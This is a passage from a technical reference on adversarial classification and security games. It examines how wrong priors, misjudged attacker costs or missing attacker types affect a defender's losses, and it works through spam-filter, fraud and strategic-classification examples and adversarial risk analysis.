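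Suppose q is really 0.8 and the spammers know it, but the provider believes it is 0.4. If the spammers assume the provider knows the truth, the low-cost spammers alter five eighths of their messages while the provider uses the plain filter. The provider expects to lose 3 but loses 3.5, and each low-cost spammer expects a payoff of 1 but gets 2.875. These strategies are not an equilibrium for either value of q, because the low-cost spammers would do better against a plain filter by altering every message. If they find out what the provider believes, they will alter every message, and the provider's loss will rise to 5.

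Both versions have the same p and p̂, but the provider's loss differs because the spammers believe different things about the provider in each. The errors in p̂ alone therefore can't determine that loss. The proof of the bound fails at its second line because the payoff against type i now also depends on what that type expected the defender to do.

The version with a loss of 5 is an equilibrium in a wider sense, because the spammers respond correctly to the plain filter, and the provider responds correctly to spammers who always alter their messages, given its mistaken belief about how many of them there are. Kojevnikov and Song (2025), in *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors*, give a general condition under which such equilibria exist. The players can disagree about the probabilities, but each must still predict the other's strategy correctly.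 *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures* (2024) also lets players be wrong about each other's strategies and about the form of the game. It uses a different solution concept, Berk-Nash equilibrium, in which each player best-responds to whichever of its own models best fits what it has observed.

### Caps that hold whatever the true distribution

In Roussillon and Loiseau's detection game, a wrong prior does limited damage even if both sides move at once. The detection probabilities π_G cap each type's expected gain regardless of the true mix of types or what the attackers believe. If a bank misjudges the mix of fraudsters and therefore sets its cap at €171, a full-value fraudster still can't expect to gain more than €171, or a half-value fraudster more than half that.

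The caps also lead to a version of the earlier bound that doesn't need the attacker to see the defender's strategy (derived for this reference). Let Ĝ be the caps the defender sets using p̂, and G* the ones it would set using p. Under the true distribution, its expected loss is at most

pₐ Σᵢ pᵢĜᵢ + the expected cost of false alarms

whatever the attackers do. The cost of false alarms depends on the caps but not on the type probabilities. Because Ĝ minimises the same expression with p̂ in place of p, the steps of the first proof give

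excess loss ≤ pₐ Σᵢ (pᵢ − p̂ᵢ)(Ĝᵢ − Gᵢ*)

measured against the equilibrium for p. In the fraud example, the right-hand side is 0.347pₐm, or 5.3 cents per payment, and the actual excess loss was 2.9 cents.

The factor pₐ keeps the defender's loss from wrong type probabilities small when attacks are rare. If fewer than two payments in a thousand are fraudulent, misjudging which fraudsters are behind them can't cost the bank much per payment, though it may still be a large share of the total loss. Attackers who misjudge the bank's beliefs can only make its loss smaller, since the caps already allow for the best attack each type could make. Roussillon and Loiseau remark that the minimax property makes the strategy robust, but the guarantee depends on the assumed gains being right. Each type's payoffs go directly into π_G, so a bank that gets them wrong no longer knows its caps.

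### Followers who need a prior of their own

Committing first protected the defender in the first proof because the attacker knew its own type. But an attacker may be uncertain about something else, such as whether an account is real or a decoy. Its response then depends on its own prior, which a defender who commits first has to allow for.

Researchers have studied this situation mostly in signalling games, where an encoder sends a message and a decoder interprets it. *Quadratic Signaling with Prior Mismatch at an Encoder and Decoder* (Kazıklı, Sarıtaş and colleagues, 2021) studies a game in which the message is a number sent through a noisy channel. Both players want the decoder to estimate the number accurately, and the encoder must also limit its signal's power. They disagree only about the number's prior distribution. In the version where the encoder commits first, it knows both priors,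 and the decoder interprets the signal using its own.

As the encoder's prior approaches the decoder's, the encoder's cost approaches its value under identical priors or something lower, so a slight mismatch of this kind can't make the encoder much worse off. If both priors are Gaussian, the cost changes continuously. If the priors are not Gaussian and the decoder's prior is the one that moves, the theorem rules out only a sudden drop in cost, so a small mismatch might still raise the cost a lot. All these results apply only near the point where the priors agree.

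The encoder's best policy is less stable than its cost. When the encoder and decoder have identical bell-curve priors, the best policy is linear: the encoder sends a scaled version of the number. In an example from Kazıklı and colleagues, the encoder believes the variance is 6.25 and the decoder believes it is 0.25. The encoder's cost is 6.12 under the best linear policy, but about 5.90 if it sends only the number's sign. In their simulations, the sign policy outperformed the linear one only when the priors were very different.

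Moving first is not a general remedy for disagreement about probabilities, and with two possible messages it can be the more fragile arrangement. Sarıtas, Gezici and Yüksel (2019), in *Hypothesis Testing under Subjective Priors and Costs as a Signaling Game*, show that small differences in priors or costs can disrupt the equilibrium when the sender commits first, but not when both sides move at once. The signal is almost always informative when the two sides have identical priors and costs, but it may carry no information when these differ.

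### When the correct model does worse

The excess loss in the first proof can't be negative, because x* is by definition the best strategy under the true distribution. *When the Correct Model Fails* (Salinas-Rodriguez, Rogers and Li, 2025) describes games in which a leader with an incorrect model of the follower ends up with a lower loss than one with the correct model.

The games last several time steps, as when a delivery robot steers around a pedestrian. The leader doesn't know how the follower will respond, so it plans with its current model and announces the plan. Partway through, it receives an updated model and replans the remaining steps, and the follower responds to the new plan.

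In one example, the game has five steps and the leader replans after the third. The leader uses the same model throughout, either correct or incorrect.

| Leader's cost | Correct model | Incorrect model |
|---|---|---|
| Before replanning | 1,443.2 | 1,227.7 |
| After replanning | 50.7 | 162.9 |
| Total | 1,493.9 | 1,390.6 |

At the start, the leader announces the sequence of moves that is best over all five steps, but the first three moves need not be the best for three steps alone. By the fourth step, the leader also has a reason to abandon the rest of the plan, because the follower has already made its early moves in response to the announcement. Game theorists call such a plan time-inconsistent. The incorrect model led the leader to announce a plan in which it made little effort, so the follower made much larger corrections early on (13.4 instead of 7.5 in the first step). The leader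 then replanned and made larger corrections itself.

If the leader had kept to its original plan, the correct model would have done better. The total cost would have been about 1,650 with the correct model and 1,920 with the incorrect one. These totals were calculated for this reference from the rounded moves published in the paper.

The second example has a different cause. The leader chooses a rule for each step that reacts to the current situation, and replanning leaves those rules unchanged. The standard solution picks each step's rule while holding the later ones fixed, which doesn't always give the best set of rules overall. The leader's cost was 347.2 with the correct model and 299.4 with the incorrect one, which happened to lead to a better set.

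Neither example contradicts the bound, which assumes that the leader picks the best of all its available strategies and keeps to it. The first leader doesn't keep to its plan, and the second doesn't search all its strategies. Both leaders are also wrong about how the follower responds, whereas the bound covers errors about how likely each type of follower is.

Despite these examples, a wrong model is a poor choice on average. Salinas-Rodriguez and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulated encounters for each setting, with followers who tracked the leader, avoided it or ignored it. Incorrect models sometimes had the lowest cost against followers who tracked or avoided the leader, but never against those who ignored it. On average, the correct model came closest to the lowest cost achieved in each run, while the incorrect models were far above it. A leader who started with equal probabilities for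 the three kinds of follower and updated them by Bayes' rule also came close to the lowest cost on average.

The result matters to a defender who announces a policy and later revises it against attackers who plan ahead. A fraudster who expects the bank to tighten its rules next month may act differently today. If attackers respond only to the current classifier, as Personnat and colleagues assume, each revision is a new commitment and the bound applies to it separately.

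## What a missing or misdescribed type costs

The bound on the excess loss from wrong probabilities holds only if the defender has the right list of attacker types and correctly predicts how each will respond. A defender who misjudges an attacker's costs prepares for the wrong response, and even a small misjudgement can greatly increase the defender's loss.

### One attempt at an unknown cost

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld study people who can change their features to get a favourable decision, such as a loan. The learner publishes a linear classifier with weights β, which accepts anyone whose weighted sum of features is high enough. A person changes their features only if this turns a rejection into an acceptance and costs less than the acceptance is worth to them.

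A matrix Σ describes the cost. In the simplest version, changing one's features by v costs √(vᵀΣv), so if Σ is diagonal, each entry sets how expensive one feature is to change. If u is the most a person will pay, they can move towards the acceptance boundary by at most

reach = u‖Σ^(−1/2)β‖ / ‖β‖

A learner who knows the cost can cancel the effect of the manipulation by moving the boundary back exactly this distance. If the learner assumes the wrong Σ, it has misdescribed the type and moves the boundary by the wrong distance.

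The learner also has only one attempt, so it can't watch how people respond and correct its estimate. *Strategic Classification under Unknown Personalized Manipulation* (Shao, Blum and Montasser, 2023) studies learning over repeated rounds when each person has their own unknown ability to manipulate. Learning can be slow in this setting. If the possible manipulations follow no simple pattern, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to the number of candidate classifiers, whereas in ordinary learning it grows only with about the logarithm of that number.

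### Two costs, two incompatible classifiers

Theorem 3.1 in Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's paper applies to any two costs, c₁ and c₂, with different matrices. For any number s between 0 and ½, there is a distribution of people and correct labels for which

- each cost has a classifier that makes no errors when people respond under that cost;
- every classifier that makes no errors under c₁ has an error rate of s under c₂, and every classifier that makes no errors under c₂ has an error rate of 1 − s under c₁.

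(The printed statement has c₂ in place of the final c₁, but the proof derives the second error rate under c₁.) With s = ½, both classifiers do no better than chance under the wrong cost, and with a smaller s, one of them misclassifies almost everyone.

An example with numbers invented for this reference shows why. Each loan applicant is a point on a plane. Qualified applicants lie along a horizontal line at height 0.02, and unqualified applicants lie along one at height −0.02. Both lines extend indefinitely in both directions, so a tilted boundary would misclassify applicants far out along them. The learner can therefore only choose the height of a horizontal boundary.

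Applicants will accept a total cost of up to 1. Moving sideways costs 1 per unit under both cost functions. Moving up costs 1 per unit under the first function and 0.91 under the second, so applicants can move up by at most 1.0 under the first and 1.1 under the second.

| Height of the boundary | Applicants can climb 1.0 | Applicants can climb 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | No errors | Accepts everyone |
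| 1.1 | Rejects everyone | No errors |

If applicants can raise their scores by 1.0, the qualified ones reach 1.02 and the unqualified ones reach 0.98, so a boundary at 1.0 separates them. If they can raise their scores by 1.1, the unqualified ones reach 1.08 and also pass. When 10% of applicants are qualified, accepting everyone gives an error rate of 90%, compared with 10% for rejecting everyone.

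The proof works the same way in any number of dimensions. Two different cost matrices give different reaches in at least one direction, so Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld place the two groups on either side of a plane perpendicular to that direction, with a gap between them smaller than the difference in reach.

Overestimating people's reach is no safer than underestimating it. The cautious boundary at 1.1 rejects every qualified applicant if their reach is only 1.0. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld explain that manipulation can help the learner when qualified people use it to correct a wrong rejection, and an overly cautious learner loses this benefit.

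### How much of this carries over to ordinary data

The learner's mistake leads to the worst case only for certain data. If the two groups in the picture were at heights 0.5 and −0.5, a boundary at 1.05 would separate them under both costs, so mistaking one cost for the other would do no harm. The smaller the error in the cost, the closer together the groups have to be before it matters.

Theorem 3.2 covers more natural data. The two classes are equally common, and each forms a round Gaussian cloud with standard deviation σ in every direction. Their centres are at μ₀ and −μ₀, so each is a distance m = ‖μ₀‖ from the midpoint. Let e be the error in the learner's estimate of people's reach in the direction of μ₀. The learner then places the boundary a distance e from where it should be, and its error rate rises by

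Φ(m/σ) − ½[Φ((m − e)/σ) + Φ((m + e)/σ)]

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The misplaced boundary causes more errors in one class and fewer in the other, and the formula gives the net increase.

The table, calculated for this reference, uses m = 2σ. With the correct cost, the error rate would be 2.3%.

| Error in the reach (e) | Error rate | Increase, in percentage points |
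|---|---|---|
| 0.1σ | 2.3% | 0.05 |
| 0.5σ | 3.7% | 1.4 |
| 1σ | 8.0% | 5.7 |
| 2σ | 25.0% | 22.7 |
| 4σ | 48.9% | 46.6 |

On this data, a small error in the reach barely raises the error rate, because the increase is proportional to the square of the error in the reach. The error rate approaches 50% only when the error in the reach exceeds the distance from the midpoint to the centre of a class.

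Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld still consider a wrong cost dangerous on Gaussian data, because a small error in the cost can mean a large error in the reach, which depends on the inverse of the cost. Someone willing to pay 1 can change a feature by 1 unit if it costs 1 per unit, and by 1.01 units if it costs 0.99. If the feature costs only 0.02 per unit, the same 0.01 error changes the reach from 50 units to 100. The learner therefore needs its most accurate cost estimates for the features that are cheapest to change.

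They also find that the excess error quickly approaches one half as the number of features, d, grows, in an illustration where m stays at 1 and σ shrinks as 1/√d. For example, suppose that the k-th diagonal entry of Σ is 1/k, so the hundredth feature costs a tenth as much to change as the first. Suppose also that people will accept a total cost of up to 1 and that the learner underestimates every entry of Σ by 10%. The increase in the error rate stays below 0.2 percentage points for up to 500 features, then reaches about 25 points at 680 features and 49 at 800 (calculated for this reference).

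Adding features has this effect only because each new feature is easier to change than the last, so the error in the reach grows until it exceeds m. If every feature were equally hard to change, the error would stay constant, and adding features would make the mistake less harmful because the classes would overlap less.

Both theorems also assume that everyone has the same cost. Suppose instead that the applicants in the picture have reaches spread evenly between 0.9 and 1.1, and that half of them are qualified. The best boundary then has an error rate of 40%. If the reaches are really spread between 1.0 and 1.2, that boundary has an error rate of 45%, while the best one still has 40%. The mistake adds 5 percentage points to the error rate instead of 50, mainly because there was no good classifier to begin with (calculated for this reference).

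In *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021) doubt that people respond as precisely as these models assume. Perfectly informed, rational people would move exactly to the cutoff or not move at all, which would leave a gap in the data just below it. They point to American credit scores from 2003, when lenders commonly used a cutoff of 620, and to restaurant ratings on Yelp, which the site rounds to the nearest half star. Neither shows a break at the cutoff. Scores in New York's high school exit exams did show a break while teachers could raise their own students' marks to a pass, but it disappeared after the state reformed the grading.

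The teachers knew the rule and controlled the score exactly. An attacker who can send a spam filter unlimited test messages is probably more like those teachers than like a loan applicant, so the sharp version of the problem may be more realistic for attacks than for lending.

Detecting attacks also differs from lending because honest users usually don't adapt to the classifier. When they don't, a cautious classifier can't shut out honest users who were counting on adapting, but a small error about how far attackers can climb can still make the classifier useless. Suppose honest messages stay at height 0.5 and attackers start at −0.5. A boundary just below 0.5 stops all the attackers if they can climb 0.99 and none of them if they can climb 1.01 (calculated for this reference).

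### Why the attacker's response jumps

As climbing takes less effort, an unqualified applicant's net benefit from it rises gradually from slightly below zero to slightly above. When it crosses zero, the applicant switches abruptly from staying put to climbing the whole way. The learner's loss depends on what the applicant does, so it jumps too.

There is no such jump when the reward is gradual. Kaur, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Feature Selection*, study formulas like the one the American Medicare programme uses to pay private insurers more for sicker patients. Insurers respond by reporting extra diagnoses. Each one raises the payment a little, so insurers report somewhat more when reporting gets somewhat cheaper. In a simple case, the learner subtracts the expected inflation from every prediction, and its excess squared error is the square of the error in that expectation.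 If the expected inflation is 1.5 and the true figure is 1.6, the excess is 0.01. Kaur and colleagues prove that, for any fixed formula, the change in squared error is at most proportional to the error in the inverse costs. Features with low manipulation costs are therefore a weak point here too, but errors about them do not cause a sudden collapse.

In Stackelberg games with a finite list of actions, jumps are normal. Gan, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, note that a slight change in the follower's payoffs can make it switch to a response that is much worse for the leader. The spam game from the beginning has this problem, as figures calculated for this reference show. When altering messages costs the spammer 2, committing to the hardened filter gives the provider a loss of 3. If the provider instead commits to using the hardened filter 75% of the time and the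 plain one otherwise, the spammer gets 1 whether or not it alters its messages. If it leaves them unaltered, the provider's loss falls to 2.5.

Suppose that altering messages actually costs the spammer 1.9. The spammer now gets 1.1 from altering them, 0.1 more than it would get otherwise, so it switches to altering them and the provider's loss rises from 2.5 to 4.5. A 5% error in the cost has raised the provider's loss by 80%.

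Personnat and colleagues show that a leader's best strategy lies at a corner of a region in which the follower's response doesn't change, which is why the provider's best mixture leaves the spammer indifferent. A leader that benefits from mixing will usually choose a strategy at which its prediction of the follower's response is least reliable.

Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, prove this for almost all finite games with one leader and one follower. If both players' payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability one the leader has a single best commitment. It is either a fixed action to which the follower has only one best response, or a mixture to which the follower has several, at least one of them worse for the leader than the one the leader is counting on. The leader can usually get almost the same payoff from a slightly different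 mixture that makes the follower strictly prefer the response the leader wants. In the spam game, using the hardened filter 80% of the time gives a loss of 2.6 and deters the spammer as long as altering messages costs more than 1.8.

Zero-sum games are an exception, because responses that are equally good for the follower are equally bad for the leader. Roussillon and Loiseau's detection game shares this property, so small errors in the payoffs cause only small losses. Suppose a bank's estimates of what a fraudster gains from an undetected payment and loses from a detected one are each off by at most €5. The fraudster's expected gain is an average of the two outcomes, so it can exceed the bank's cap by at most €5 (derived for this reference). Even if the fraudster switches to a completely different payment, the bank loses only what the fraudster gains.

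That protection covers only the types on the bank's list. It doesn't limit what a fraudster can gain by testing stolen cards with small payments and then selling the ones that work.

### Attackers who are nearly indifferent

*Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed et al., 2026) measured how much a defender loses by being wrong about an attacker that is indifferent between targets. The defender hides decoys in a simulated network of 16 machines with real, publicly documented vulnerabilities. The attacker knows how likely each machine is to have a decoy and picks one machine to attack. The parameter λ measures how reliably it picks the best target. At λ = 0 it chooses at random, and as λ grows it approaches a best response.

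The defender's standard strategy is optimal if the attacker best-responds perfectly and breaks ties in the defender's favor. It leaves the attacker indifferent among five machines. Under these assumptions the defender's payoff is −76.92, but against simulated attackers with λ between 0.5 and 50 it was between −77.41 and −77.45. A hundredfold difference in λ changed the payoff by only 0.04, while the failure of the tie-breaking assumption lowered it by about half a point.

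That loss depends on how much the tied targets differ in value to the defender. In the example above, they differ by at most 1.3 points. Rahman and colleagues also scored the vulnerabilities under an older version of the same rating system, which left the attacker indifferent between nine machines whose values to the defender ranged from −63.1 to −91.7. The defender expected −63.1 and got about −80.

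They then computed strategies for attackers with an assumed λ and tested them against attackers with a different one. These strategies beat the standard one in all 144 comparisons across four games, even when the assumed λ was wrong by a factor of 100. In the first game, the margins were 0.03 to 0.49 points. The paper also reports gains of 46% to 175% from a separate set of runs. Those gains are hard to reconcile with such small margins on a payoff of about −77.

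Rahman and colleagues conclude that errors about the attacker matter mainly when they change what happens among targets that are tied in their appeal to the attacker. Their evidence comes from simulated attackers and from networks built with the same eight vulnerabilities. They varied how the attacker makes decisions but did not test a defender with wrong estimates of the attacker's payoffs. The conclusion probably extends to wrong payoffs because, as Gan and colleagues point out, a small payoff error makes the attacker's true best response look slightly suboptimal. A defender who gets a payoff slightly wrong will therefore mispredict the attacker only where two targets are almost equally attractive, and the standard strategy deliberately creates such ties.

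### Types with no probability

Leaving an attacker type off the defender's list effectively gives it a probability of zero. In the earlier example of classifiers hardened to different strengths, suppose the defender has only thought of clean text and strength-1 attacks. Under the losses assumed there, the most hardened classifier, L₂, isn't the best choice against either, and no probabilities over that list would lead the defender to use it, even if most texts were really strength-3 attacks.

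A defender can also list a type without having a classifier trained for it, as with strength 3 in the text experiment by Dasgupta and colleagues.

A type with zero prior probability stays at zero however well it fits the observations. Bayes' rule multiplies each type's prior probability by how well that type predicts the observations, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the prior is zero, the result is always zero. A type with a small prior probability can still become more probable as evidence arrives.

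When the attacker's true type is missing or misdescribed, the defender's beliefs settle on a wrong type. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) gives the standard result for a finite list of possibilities, which is that the probability concentrates on the one closest to the truth. The closest possibility is the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much worse than the truth a possibility predicts the data on average. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) credits the general result to a 1966 paper by Berk. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* proves a version for priors over infinitely many possibilities, so a continuous prior has the same problem if it excludes the true value.

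For example, suppose an email provider considers two types of spammer equally likely. One alters 10% of its messages and the other alters 60%, whichever filter the provider uses. The real spammer alters 35%. After 100 messages, 35 of them altered, the provider puts the odds that it faces the 60% type at about 22,000 to 1, and more messages would make it more certain. With the payoffs from the spam example, it therefore chooses the hardened filter and has an expected loss of 3.35, compared with 2.75 for the plain filter. If it had given a 35% type a prior probability of 0.1%, that type's probability would now be above 99% (all calculated for this reference).

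The closest type in this sense is the one that predicts the data best, but the best defence against that type may not work well against the real attacker. Here, a provider that believed it faced the 10% type would have chosen the right filter, even though that type fits the data worse.

A provider can't assign even a small probability to a type it hasn't thought of, but it can still find out that its list is wrong by checking whether any listed type makes the observations plausible. A spammer of the 60% type would alter 35 or fewer messages out of 100 less than one time in a million, and the 10% type fits even worse. Applying Bayes' rule doesn't reveal this problem, because the rule only compares the listed types with each other.

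## Modelling the attacker without a shared prior

Adversarial risk analysis gives the defender a prior without assuming, as Harsanyi did, that the attacker shares it. David Ríos Insua, Jesús Ríos and David Banks introduced the method in 2009, and Roi Naveiro, Víctor Gallego and others later applied it to machine learning. The method solves only the defender's decision problem and treats the attacker's choice as an uncertain event, which the defender forecasts by simulating attackers.

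### The case against the common prior

In *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020) use an auction to show why a common prior is unrealistic. Two bidders may well disagree about what the item is worth to a third, and each will keep their own estimate secret. The assumption is even less realistic in security, because attackers hide what they want and know, so a defender can't confirm that their beliefs match its own.

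Some critics of game theory also object that its solutions are often sensitive to payoffs the defender can only guess, and that a game may have several equilibria with no clear way to choose among them. They concede that none of these criticisms is decisive and that game theorists have worked hard to answer them.

### Simulating the attacker

In *Adversarial classification*, Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018) apply the method to spam filtering and call the result ACRA. Only spammers alter their messages. An attack a turns the original message x into the message x′ that the filter receives. The method has five steps:

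1. The defender chooses probability distributions for what it doesn't know about the spammer. These cover the spammer's utility if the filter catches the message, U(caught, a), its utility if the filter misses it, U(missed, a), and the probability P(a) that the spammer itself gives to being caught. The utilities include the cost of the attack.
2. The defender draws one value of each quantity, which gives it one simulated spammer.
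3. It finds the attack that maximises this spammer's expected utility, P(a) · U(caught, a) + [1 − P(a)] · U(missed, a).
4. It repeats the draw many times. The share of simulated spammers who turn x into x′ is its forecast, f(x → x′).
5. When a message x′ arrives, the defender considers every original that could have led to it.

If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the filter flags x′ as spam when

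p(spam) · Σₓ f(x → x′) p(x | spam) > p(legitimate) · p(x′ | legitimate)

An ordinary filter uses p(x′ | spam) instead of the sum, so it treats the message as unaltered. Both filters learn how common each message is from clean training mail. If the mistakes are not equally bad, the defender multiplies the left side by what it gains from catching a spam message and the right side by what it loses from flagging a legitimate one.

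### One good word

This example uses invented numbers. Suppose 40% of mail is spam. Of the spam, 80% contains "prize" but not "meeting", 5% contains both words, and the rest contains neither. Of the legitimate mail, 10% contains "prize" but not "meeting", 10% contains both, and the rest doesn't contain "prize". A spammer can add the good word "meeting" at some cost, and gets nothing if the filter catches the message.

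The defender simulates five spammers who each start with a "prize" message:

| Gain if delivered | Cost of adding the word | Believed chance of being caught without it | Believed chance of being caught with it | Expected utility without it | Expected utility with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 90% | 30% | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 80% | 50% | 0.6 | −0.5 |
| 6 | 1 | 90% | 40% | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 1 | 80% | 40% | 0.8 | 1.4 |
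| 2 | 1 | 70% | 50% | 0.6 | 0.0 |

Three of the five add the word, so the forecast is 60%. A real application would use many more draws.

When a message containing both words arrives, an ordinary filter compares 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 for spam with 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.06 for legitimate mail, and lets it through. ACRA also counts the spam that originally contained only "prize", which raises the spam figure to 0.4 × (0.05 + 0.6 × 0.80) = 0.212. This is higher than 0.06, so ACRA flags the message.

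The forecast makes a message that contains only "prize" less suspicious. Spammers would have added a word to 60% of such spam, so only 40% arrives in this form. The figure for spam is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.80 = 0.128, which is still above 0.06.

Any forecast between 12.5% and 81.25% leads to the same two decisions. With a forecast above 81.25%, the filter accepts messages that contain only "prize", because a spammer would probably have altered such a message before sending it. If spammers have stopped adding words, this filter misses the 80% of spam that an ordinary filter would have caught.

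### The spam experiments

Naveiro and colleagues tested ACRA on the *Spambase* emails, recording only whether each of 54 words was present. They trained a naive Bayes filter on three quarters of the emails, attacked the spam in the remaining quarter, and averaged the results over 100 random splits. ACRA used the same naive Bayes estimates, so the two filters differed only in how they treated attacks. In the two-word test, ACRA used a random half of the possible original emails to save time.

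| Filter | Words added to spam | Accuracy | Legitimate mail flagged | Spam missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | at most 1 | 76.1% | 6.8% | 50.0% |
| ACRA | at most 1 | 91.9% | 1.9% | 17.7% |
| Naive Bayes | at most 2 | 72.4% | 6.6% | 60.1% |
| ACRA | at most 2 | 90.4% | 3.7% | 18.7% |

(The paper prints the 6.8% as 0.680, which must be a misprint because it is incompatible with the accuracy in the same row.)

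With two added words, naive Bayes missed all the spam in two other email collections, Enron-Spam and Ling-Spam. ACRA missed 30.5% and 5.7%.

ACRA was more accurate on attacked mail than naive Bayes was on clean mail (88.6%). Naveiro and colleagues attribute part of this to how little effort it takes to add a word. Their simulated spammers almost always add one, so a message that looks like unaltered spam is probably legitimate, and ACRA therefore flags less legitimate mail. The same reasoning caused problems in the "prize" example. The tests ran ACRA on attacked mail, so they don't show how much spam it would miss if spammers stopped adding words.

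The tests also gave ACRA a very good model of the attacker. The simulated spammer gained 5 from a missed message, and lost 5 from a caught one and 0.5 per word. The defender's distributions had these values as their averages, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for the gain and the loss. A spammer who gained 8 from a missed message would have been 30 standard deviations from the average, so the defender had in effect ruled that spammer out.

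In one experiment, Naveiro and colleagues tested ACRA with a wrong model of the attacker. They varied the spammer's belief about being caught and compared ACRA with a game-theoretic filter that treats this belief as known. When the belief was close to the assumed value, ACRA did about as well as the game-theoretic filter if it assumed little uncertainty, and worse if it assumed a lot. When the belief was far from the assumed value, ACRA did better, and its accuracy stayed above 89%. In a version that added uniform random errors to the belief, ACRA's accuracy stayed above 87%.

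These errors were random and centred on the defender's guess, so some spammers were more confident than the defender assumed and others less. The experiment didn't test a defender who misjudges all spammers in the same direction, or one who is wrong about their gains and costs.

ACRA requires a lot of computation, because the defender has to simulate attacks on every possible original of every message. Considering only a random half of the originals lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 90.5% and halved the typical running time. Using a tenth lowered accuracy to 84.1%, which was still better than naive Bayes.

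If the defender simulates fewer spammers to save time, some attacks may never come up, and the forecast would give them zero probability. To prevent this, Naveiro and colleagues suggest adding one to the count of every attack. With 1,000 draws and 45 possible attacks, an attack that never came up would then have a probability of about 0.1%.

### Malware and handwritten digits

ACRA needs a model of how common each message is among spam, which many classifiers don't provide. *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks*, by Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), removes this requirement and allows more than two classes. Its rule picks the label with the highest value of

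Σₓ p(label | x) p(x | x′)

so any classifier that gives label probabilities will do. To sample likely originals, the defender draws a clean input, simulates an attack on it, and keeps the input if the result is close enough to x′.

The new method was tested on software files that were either harmless or one of three kinds of malware. Each file had 76 yes-or-no features, and the attacker could change one. The underlying classifier was 68% accurate on unaltered files and 52% accurate on attacked ones. The new method raised accuracy on attacked files to 66%.

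A simpler defence treated every possible original file within one change of the received file as equally likely. Its accuracy was also 52%, so knowing how many features the attacker could change did not help without predicting which ones it would change. As in the spam tests, though, the defender's distributions were centred on the attacker's true values.

Simulating originals takes too long for images, so Gallego and colleagues trained a small neural network on simulated attacks whose size and number of steps varied at random. On handwritten digits, this network withstood two standard attacks better than one with ordinary adversarial training. Their training also penalised the network for treating clean and attacked images differently, so the improvement may not come from the uncertainty about the attacker.

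### Where the distributions come from

Naveiro and colleagues consider the spammer's gains fairly easy to model. They use gamma distributions, which a defender can specify from a best guess and a sense of how far off it might be. If the defender knows only which outcomes the attacker prefers, it can discard draws that rank them wrongly. A defender with records of past attacks can use their frequencies.

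Expert judgement is often the only source of information about the attacker. An expert could estimate the probability of an attack directly, but in adversarial risk analysis the expert instead estimates how likely the attack is to succeed and how likely success would have to be for the attacker to try. Suppose the expert's best guesses are 60% and 40%. If the expert were certain of both, the probability of an attack would be 100%. If the error in the difference between them has a standard deviation of 20 points, the probability falls to 84%, and with a standard deviation of 100 points it falls to 58% (calculated for this reference).

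Gomez, Rios and colleagues (2024), in *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition*, tested this approach on 96 people in April 2019. The participants forecast whether each of three events would happen within 30 days: Theresa May calling an election, Coca-Cola's chief executive announcing a marijuana drink, and Rafael Nadal playing in a hard-court competition. They forecast the events directly and then estimated the two ingredients. The measure was the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), so lower is better.

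Forecasts built from estimated utilities and beliefs beat direct forecasts on average under three rules that allowed for uncertainty or randomness in the decision. They did worse than direct forecasts under a rule that treated the utilities and beliefs as known, and therefore almost always gave 0% or 100%. This supports using a distribution over the attacker's utilities and beliefs instead of a single guess.

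It is weaker evidence of whether people can predict attackers. About half of the combined forecasts scored worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%, which means they leaned toward the wrong answer. Their advantage therefore probably came from being less extreme. One of the three successful rules can't give a probability below 27% or above 73% (calculated for this reference). The people in the questions also weren't the participants' adversaries, and had less reason than an attacker to hide their plans.

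### Where the regress stops

The spammer's belief about being caught is the hardest part to model, because it depends on what the spammer thinks the defender expects. This brings back the regress that Harsanyi avoided by assuming a common prior. In adversarial risk analysis, the defender models as many levels of this reasoning as it has information about, then adopts a non-informative distribution, one that favours no particular answer. Banks and colleagues cite experiments in which people rarely reasoned more than two levels deep, so a few levels may be enough against human attackers.

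Naveiro and colleagues stop at the first level in their experiments. They centre the spammer's belief on the defender's probability that the altered message is spam, and add some spread around it. They call this a heuristic, and it assumes the spammer sees the filter roughly as the defender does.

Even a non-informative distribution can determine which defence the defender picks. In the spam game from the beginning, suppose both sides move simultaneously, 80% of spammers can alter their messages at a cost of 2, and the rest never alter theirs. A low-cost spammer alters its messages if it thinks the provider uses the hardened filter less than 75% of the time. The provider has no idea what these spammers believe.

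- If it treats every probability from 0 to 100% as equally likely, it expects three quarters of the low-cost spammers to alter their messages, which is 60% of all spammers. It then uses the hardened filter.
- If it assumes that each spammer is certain of one filter or the other, with equal chances, it expects 40% of all spammers to alter their messages. It then uses the plain filter.

Neither assumption favours one filter over the other, but they lead to opposite choices (calculated for this reference).

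### The prior in another form

In adversarial risk analysis, the defender doesn't need a prior that the attacker shares, but it still needs distributions over the attacker's gains, costs and beliefs. These can also be wrong, so a critic could object that the defender still has the problem of choosing a prior.

When the defender commits first, the objection is exactly right. Banks and colleagues prove that adversarial risk analysis and Bayesian Nash equilibrium then give the defender the same answer. Let aᵢ(d) be type i's best response to the defence d, and let U(d, a) be the defender's payoff. Then

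Σᵢ p̂ᵢ U(d, aᵢ(d)) = Σₐ p̂(a | d) U(d, a)

where p̂(a | d) is the total prior probability of the types that respond to d with attack a. The left side averages over types, as a Bayesian game does. The right side averages over forecast attacks. The two are equal because the right side only groups together the types that choose the same attack. A wrong distribution therefore causes the same excess loss under either method.

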